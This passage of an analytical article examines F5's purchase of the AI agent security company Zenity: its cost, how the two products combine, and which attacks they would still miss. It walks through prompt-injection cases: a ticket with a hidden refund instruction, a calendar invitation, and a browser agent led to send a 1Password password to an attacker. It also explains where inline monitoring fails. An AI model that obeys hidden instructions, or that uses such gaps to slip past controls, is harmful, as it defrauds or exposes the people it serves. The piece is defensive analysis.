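KBY Technologies also cites a report by the trade publication GovInfoSecurity that Zenity has more than 50 enterprise customers. Based on the estimates above, each pays at most $540,000 to $800,000 a year on average. F5 would need about 110 to 170 Zenity customers to reach $90 million at those prices. That seems feasible for a company with F5's reach, although many of the largest and most eager buyers may already use Zenity.

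In the meantime, the purchase will reduce F5's profit. *F5 to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity for $700 Million* (Faisal, 2026) reports that F5 cut its forecast of adjusted earnings for fiscal 2027 from $18.00–$18.30 a share to $17.25–$17.55. F5's June results imply that it has about 57.5 million shares, so the 75-cent cut comes to about $43 million, more than twice the revenue F5 expects from Zenity that year.

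F5 expects the purchase to lower its operating margin by about one percentage point in fiscal 2027. Its adjusted operating margin was 35% in the June quarter. Deutscher reports that F5 does not expect the margin to grow again until fiscal 2029.

Investors were already nervous about F5's spending. *F5 stock suffers worst day in more than a decade* (Bishop, 2026) reports that F5's shares fell by about 20% on 28 October after the company forecast slower revenue growth and lower margins. F5 also planned to double its number of salespeople specialising in AI security and to increase its marketing of those products even more sharply. Buying Zenity gives those salespeople another product to sell, but it also means a further cut to profits five weeks after the first bad forecast.

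F5 softened the news by raising its forecast for fiscal 2027 revenue growth from 8–9% to 9–10%. Zenity's $20 million accounts for just over half of the increase. Deutscher reports that F5 attributed the rest to "increased visibility" into the year ahead, which presumably means it was more confident about sales of its existing products.

### How the two products are meant to work together

Zenity contributes knowledge of what each agent is for, and F5 contributes inline enforcement, which blocks an agent's requests at a point they must pass through. Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, wrote that "a perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action", Otto reports. An ordinary traffic filter checks whether a request is well formed, comes from a valid account and is free of known attacks. A fraudulent refund from the shop's ticket agent could pass all those checks.

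Suppose a stranger's ticket contains a hidden instruction to refund $5,000 to a new card. With the combined product, the defence would work roughly like this:

1. Zenity examines the agent's instructions and permissions and records that it refunds lost parcels to the card used for the order, up to $200.
2. Zenity passes these limits to F5's software, which sits in front of the shop's payment system.
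3. The agent reads the ticket, follows the hidden instruction and sends a request for the $5,000 refund.
4. F5's software receives the request before the payment system does, compares it with the limits and refuses it.
5. F5 sends a record of the request to Zenity, which uses such records to improve its models of how agents behave.

The improved models then give F5 a better picture of what is normal for each agent. F5 wants this exchange of traffic data and knowledge about the agents to run continuously. François Locoh-Donou, F5's chief executive, told GovInfoSecurity that context alone "can only raise an alert", while control without context "risks blocking legitimate work". He understates what Zenity can do, since it can already block tool calls in Copilot Studio, but he is right that it can't do so everywhere.

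Inline enforcement has a clear advantage over the connection to Copilot Studio. By default, Copilot Studio runs a tool if Zenity doesn't answer within a second. A request that has to pass through F5's software can't reach its destination until the software forwards it, and the customer decides what happens when a check fails. The agent can also continue with the rest of its work, as in Anand's example of an agent that reads a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction. F5 blocks the instruction, and the agent still deals with the meeting.

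This works only if F5 can identify which agent sent a request. If the ticket agent uses a clerk's login, its refunds look the same as hers, and F5 can't limit the agent's refunds without also limiting the clerk's. The shop would have to give the agent its own login or have it label its requests.

Anything in the path of an application's traffic also delays every request a little, and asking a language model to judge the agent's intent could take far longer than looking up a limit. F5 will therefore probably enforce fixed limits that Zenity has worked out in advance, and leave the harder judgements for a few risky requests or make them afterwards and send an alert. A fixed limit could stop the $5,000 refund, but it wouldn't help much with a $40 refund for a parcel that actually arrived.

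### What would still get through

F5 can block only the traffic that crosses its equipment. When an agent in Salesforce changes a customer record there, the whole operation may take place on Salesforce's servers. A coding agent that deletes files on a programmer's laptop may send no network request. In these cases, the customer would still depend on Zenity's connection to Salesforce or its program on the laptop.

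Anand's example of the calendar invitation closely resembles Zenity's attack on Comet, in which the browser's agent took a password from a 1Password vault. F5's equipment would probably have missed that attack if it stood only in front of the employer's own applications. Comet ran on the user's computer, opened 1Password's website and sent the password to the attacker's server, none of which is behind that equipment. The employer could catch the password being sent out by filtering all outgoing web traffic, but that requires a different set-up, and employees who work from home may bypass the filter.

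F5 could also let through a harmful request that looks right. If the ticket agent emailed one customer's address to another, F5 would have to handle the shop's mail, read the message and know which customer placed the order to catch the mistake. A limit on payments wouldn't catch it, so somebody would have to write a rule that compares the two customers, as they would with Zenity alone.

The feedback loop could make some problems harder to find. If the ticket agent has refunded every complaint since its first day, this will look normal in the traffic records, and a model trained on them may not flag it. Some customers, especially banks and hospitals, may also object to F5 using their traffic records to train Zenity's models.

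Attackers also target the equipment that traffic passes through. Researchers recently released five exploits for NGINX, F5's widely used web server software, and one can take over the machine behind the server, according to a summary of another article on Otto's page. A company that relies on F5 to restrain its agents would have to install security updates quickly.

### Combining Zenity with F5's earlier purchases

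In announcing the deal, F5 promised "one set of controls" for users, models and agents, according to the opening of its press release, carried by Targeted News Service. F5 is acquiring most of the technology for these controls. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, whose software tests AI models for weaknesses and screens what goes into and out of them. It later bought SurePath AI, which monitors how employees use AI. KBY Technologies reports that the analyst firm Futurum counts Zenity as F5's fourth AI-related purchase since June 2025.

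Zenity costs F5 nearly four times as much as CalypsoAI did. F5 expected the CalypsoAI purchase to have no material effect on its revenue or operating results, according to Help Net Security's *F5 moves to secure generative AI with CalypsoAI acquisition*. The Zenity purchase is large enough to change F5's profit forecast, so F5's managers will have to explain to shareholders how well Zenity is doing.

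F5 already uses SurePath AI's data on a company's AI use to help decide which risks to test for and which to block, according to Entrepreneur India's *F5 Acquires SurePath AI, Launches AI Security Platform for CISOs*. Zenity could extend this to agents. For example, if SurePath AI detected that an employee had started using an unapproved agent, Zenity could identify what the agent can access, and F5's software could block it from the payment system.

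That is difficult because each product has its own way of identifying users, writing rules and recording events. One product may identify the ticket agent by a login, and another only by a network address. A rule that applies to all the products needs a reliable way to match these identifiers. KBY Technologies doubts that the four purchases form a single product yet. It advises customers to expect separate consoles and licences until F5 can show a single policy that covers models, users and agents.

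F5 will also need Zenity's staff to do this work, which explains the retention equity. Otto reports that Zenity Labs has more than 30 threat researchers. The lab also co-leads work on the list of the ten main risks of agent-based applications published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. If the researchers and engineers left after the sale, F5 would still own the software but would struggle to keep up with new agents and new attacks.

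### Independence and Microsoft

Zenity has told customers that they need a supplier that isn't tied to one agent platform. Selling to F5 weakens that argument less than selling to Microsoft or Amazon would have, because F5's main business is protecting and delivering applications wherever they run. A bank could still use Zenity to check Microsoft's agents without relying only on Microsoft's judgement.

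Existing customers have more reason to worry about what F5 will do with the product. GovInfoSecurity reports that F5 will keep selling Zenity as a separate online service, but KBY Technologies could not find that promise in F5's press release. Faisal writes that F5 intends to integrate the two companies fully. F5 could do both, but its engineers' time is limited, and the most useful new features may require F5 equipment that some customers don't have. KBY Technologies suggests that customers ask for written assurances about support, where their data is kept and the connections they rely on.

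Zenity's connection to Copilot Studio is the most delicate. Futurum notes that Zenity has ties to Copilot Studio and supplies information Microsoft uses to score agents' risks, but will soon belong to F5, which competes with Microsoft in security. Futurum leaves open how Microsoft will respond, and KBY Technologies had seen no comment from Microsoft in the first days after the announcement.

Microsoft probably won't shut Zenity out, since CrowdStrike, a much larger competitor, already uses the same connection. Shutting Zenity out would also annoy large customers that run it alongside Microsoft's agents. Zenity is more likely to lose access gradually, with Microsoft giving new information about agents to its own Defender first and to other companies later. Once M12 has sold its shares, Microsoft will also have less reason to help Zenity succeed.

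F5's equipment can remove only part of Zenity's dependence on Microsoft. If a Copilot Studio agent calls the bank's own payment system, the request can pass through F5's equipment, which can block it without Microsoft's help. But if the agent sends a file from one Microsoft service to another, Zenity still needs Microsoft to check with it before the agent acts.
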